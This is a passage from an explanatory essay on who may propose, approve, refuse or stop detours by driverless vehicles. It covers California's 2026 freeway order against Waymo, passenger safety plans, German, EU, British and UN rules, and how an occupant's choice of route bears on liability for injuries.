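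The department used this power on 11 November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the order applies to both the company's deployment permit and its permit for driverless testing. The department cited an "imminent hazard" to the public because the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. CBS News reported that the department complained that the November incidents had followed both an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective work after May.

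Under the April rules, Waymo must submit data on its changes to show that it has fixed the deficiencies that led to the order. Once the department is satisfied, it must lift the restriction, but there is no fixed date. The journalist Andrew Hawkins told KJZZ on 23 November that Waymo might return to freeways sooner than people expected because it had already sent out new software. The order still appeared to be in force in early December.

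Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in its other markets on the same day. The company had allowed its cars on freeways in 5 of its 13 operating areas, according to WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). Riders in Phoenix and Los Angeles now see the same thing on the app, but for different reasons. Waymo can end the pause in Phoenix by itself but needs the state's agreement to end it in Los Angeles.

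A regulator can remove a road from everyone's choice, including the operator's. This makes some trips worse for riders. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* pointed out that without freeways a trip's route, length and price compared with an Uber could all change considerably. Philip Koopman, the safety researcher, expected the biggest loss to be airport trips, and said that reaching San Francisco's airport on surface streets was "not a lot of fun". He still welcomed the order.

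Even a full right to choose routes wouldn't have let those riders insist on the freeway. A company that applies for a permit must certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside their operational design domain, so an override that sent a car outside that domain would make the certification false. The company must also give local authorities a list of the public roads its cars will use. Outsiders could start from that list to check which streets an operator leaves out.

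Officials can also close a much smaller area, and do it faster. When an emergency official sends an electronic message marking out a zone, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. A car partway along a street its occupant chose would then leave that street. If a car has an override system, the rules require that police and firefighters be able to use it to immobilise or move the car.

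The rules are more explicit about detours for heavy trucks. When no driver is present, remote staff must follow the directions of first responders and traffic controllers. If the truck may be too tall, too long or too heavy for the detour, the company must have it park legally while someone checks. Staff can't rely only on an ordinary commercial map, and they may use an alternative route only when safety requires the truck to keep moving, never for a commercial reason. These rules don't cover robotaxis, but they show that a regulator can specify who decides on a detour and for what purposes.

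In the case of the worker hit on the coned path, the department would ask whether Waymo's cars are safe to operate on such paths. Saying that the passenger chose the path would not answer that question, and it might hurt Waymo's case, because the passenger could choose the path only if Waymo had offered it on the screen.

### The passenger safety plan

In California, a company also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission to charge for driverless rides. The Commission leaves road safety to the DMV and focuses on passengers. *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026) lists what a company's passenger safety plan must cover. The list includes how the company will limit risks to riders, respond to unsafe situations, teach people about the service, answer their calls and handle complaints, but it doesn't include a choice of route.

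The plan that Waymo filed in January 2026 gives riders the familiar controls, such as changing the destination and pulling over. Two smaller features come closer to a choice of route:

- After a rider taps "Pull ahead", the car shows the new dropoff point it has picked, and the rider can accept it or cancel.
- A setting for people who want to walk less lets the car take a longer route to stop nearer the door.

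The first is a small working example of a car proposing and its occupant approving. It works at the kerb, where the car has already stopped and nobody is in a hurry.

The plan also describes how Waymo routes the rest of its fleet away from a closure that one car has found. Waymo typically answers riders' calls and chats within 60 seconds. The April rules give the company 30 seconds to answer an emergency official.

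Commission staff approved the plan on 14 August 2026. San Diego's public transport agency had protested, partly because cities have no say over where the cars operate. Waymo replied that the Commission had already refused to give cities a veto, and the staff ruled that the objection was a matter of policy, which they couldn't consider when checking a plan. Huneycutt directs such objections to a separate rulemaking that is still open. Anyone who wants riders to have a say over detours would probably have to argue for it there too.

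### Germany, the EU, Britain and the UN

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving, which amended its Road Traffic Act, comes closest to a formal procedure for approving a way round an obstacle. Every vehicle it covers needs a technical supervisor, a person who can switch off the driving function remotely and clear the vehicle to make a manoeuvre. If the car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as by crossing a solid line to get past roadworks, it must first enter a minimal risk condition. It then proposes possible manoeuvres and sends the supervisor data about the scene. The supervisor approves a manoeuvre only if the data are good enough to judge it and it wouldn't endanger traffic.

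The supervisor must therefore approve such a manoeuvre, but not an ordinary detour along open streets. The car must also refuse a manoeuvre set by the supervisor if it would endanger people. Occupants have no part in this exchange. The supervisor must contact them as soon as the car has stopped in a minimal risk condition, but they can then only ask questions, not approve or veto the manoeuvre.

EU Regulation 2022/1426, which sets technical requirements for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles, requires that occupants be able to request a minimal risk manoeuvre to stop the vehicle. The system still chooses how and where to stop. If the design includes an employee of the operator, on board or remote, that person can confirm a manoeuvre that the stationary vehicle proposes and can change the itinerary, but can't drive. The regulation thus treats managing the itinerary as a job for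 staff rather than ordinary passengers.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 mainly sets out which companies are responsible for what. One company must take responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives. If nobody on board is in charge of the vehicle, a licensed operator is also responsible for detecting and dealing with problems during the trip. A person who is in charge but isn't driving is immune from most offences that arise from how the car drives itself. A robotaxi passenger isn't in charge. The Act doesn't give passengers a right to approve or refuse a detour, or to stop the car, though regulations and permit conditions could.

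In June 2026 the UN's forum on vehicle standards approved rules that *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. One of them, number 185, covers cars, buses, lorries and other vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks such rules. The United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the underlying 1958 agreement six months to object, so the regulation can't count as adopted before late January 2027. The United States isn't part of that agreement.

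Regulation 185 covers vehicle approval, so national law probably determines who may choose a route once a vehicle is in service. But the drafters considered people outside the car who may forbid a route. Under a British working paper from April 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the driving system would respond to instructions from "road safety agents", such as an order to pull over or avoid a specific road. The adopted wording may differ.

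| | Proposes a way round | Approves it | Can refuse it | Can stop the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Car or operator's staff | Operator, within its permit | Operator, DMV, emergency officials | Operator, police; Waymo riders can request a pullover |
| Germany | Car | Supervisor, if it would break a traffic rule | Supervisor; the car, if people would be in danger | Supervisor |
| EU 2022/1426 | Car | Operator's staff, where the design includes them | Operator's staff | Occupants can request a stop |
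| Britain | Left to the operator | Left to the operator, within its authorisation | Operator, regulator | Left to regulations and permits |
| UN 185 | Probably national law | Probably national law | Road safety agents (April paper) | Road safety agents (April paper) |

No row in the table gives an occupant the power to approve or refuse a detour, but that doesn't forbid an operator to offer that choice. For instance, a German robotaxi company could let riders choose between two open streets, since neither street would need the supervisor's approval.

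### When the occupant is hurt

Consent is more of a problem if the occupant is injured too. Suppose she breaks an arm when the car hits the barrier beside the coned path. The operator might argue that she should bear part of the loss because she chose the path after seeing a note that the fleet rarely drove there.

California reduces an injured person's damages by their share of the fault. If an occupant's damages were $200,000 and a jury held her 10% responsible, she would receive $180,000. To get that reduction, the operator would have to show that she was careless and that her carelessness contributed to the injury. It would be hard to call her careless for picking a route the operator had approved, since the operator knows far more about routes than she does.

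The operator has a stronger argument that the occupant is responsible if the screen gave a specific warning that she understood. Suppose it showed that one road had standing water, and she chose that road to save 2 minutes. But the warning would also be evidence against the operator, which shouldn't have offered a road it knew had standing water.

An operator could ask riders to give up their claims in advance. Since 1963, California courts have refused to enforce some such releases where the service matters to the public and the customer can't realistically bargain. It is less certain whether they would strike a release from a robotaxi's terms, or whether a robotaxi company owes the especially high duty of care that California imposes on common carriers, such as bus companies.

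The argument that passengers accept the risks of a route they agree to is weaker in Germany and Britain. In Germany, a vehicle's keeper can't exclude or limit its strict liability for injuring passengers it carries commercially for payment. Under Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988, a passenger's willingness to accept the risk of negligent driving doesn't cancel the driver's liability where insurance is compulsory. Agreeing to a route therefore doesn't waive the passenger's claim, but courts in both countries can reduce damages for a passenger's own carelessness, which might include a foolish choice of route.

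An occupant who chooses a route accepts that the trip may be slow, bumpy or dark, but she doesn't consent to bad driving, just as a taxi passenger who asks for the back street doesn't agree to the driver hitting a wall. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, similarly argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility shouldn't pass to the user while the system is driving.

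Owners of private self-driving cars may find this harder to argue. In California, an owner must accept an agreement before first use certifying that they understand what the system can and can't do, and the manual must set out both the owner's and the manufacturer's responsibilities. An owner who skipped a software update, or ignored a clear instruction not to use the system in certain conditions, has done more than choose a route. A passenger in the owner's car may not have seen the agreement or the manual.

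Resolving these disputes depends on a record of what the occupant saw. California requires cars to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and companies to keep it for three years. In the earlier example of a closure 900 metres ahead, the occupant had 90 seconds to answer, so she could have tapped the screen a minute before that recording had to begin. The sensor data also wouldn't show which routes the car had offered or how it had labelled them. An operator that wants to rely on an occupant's choice should have to keep the whole prompt, with the time of the answer, and give the occupant a copy.
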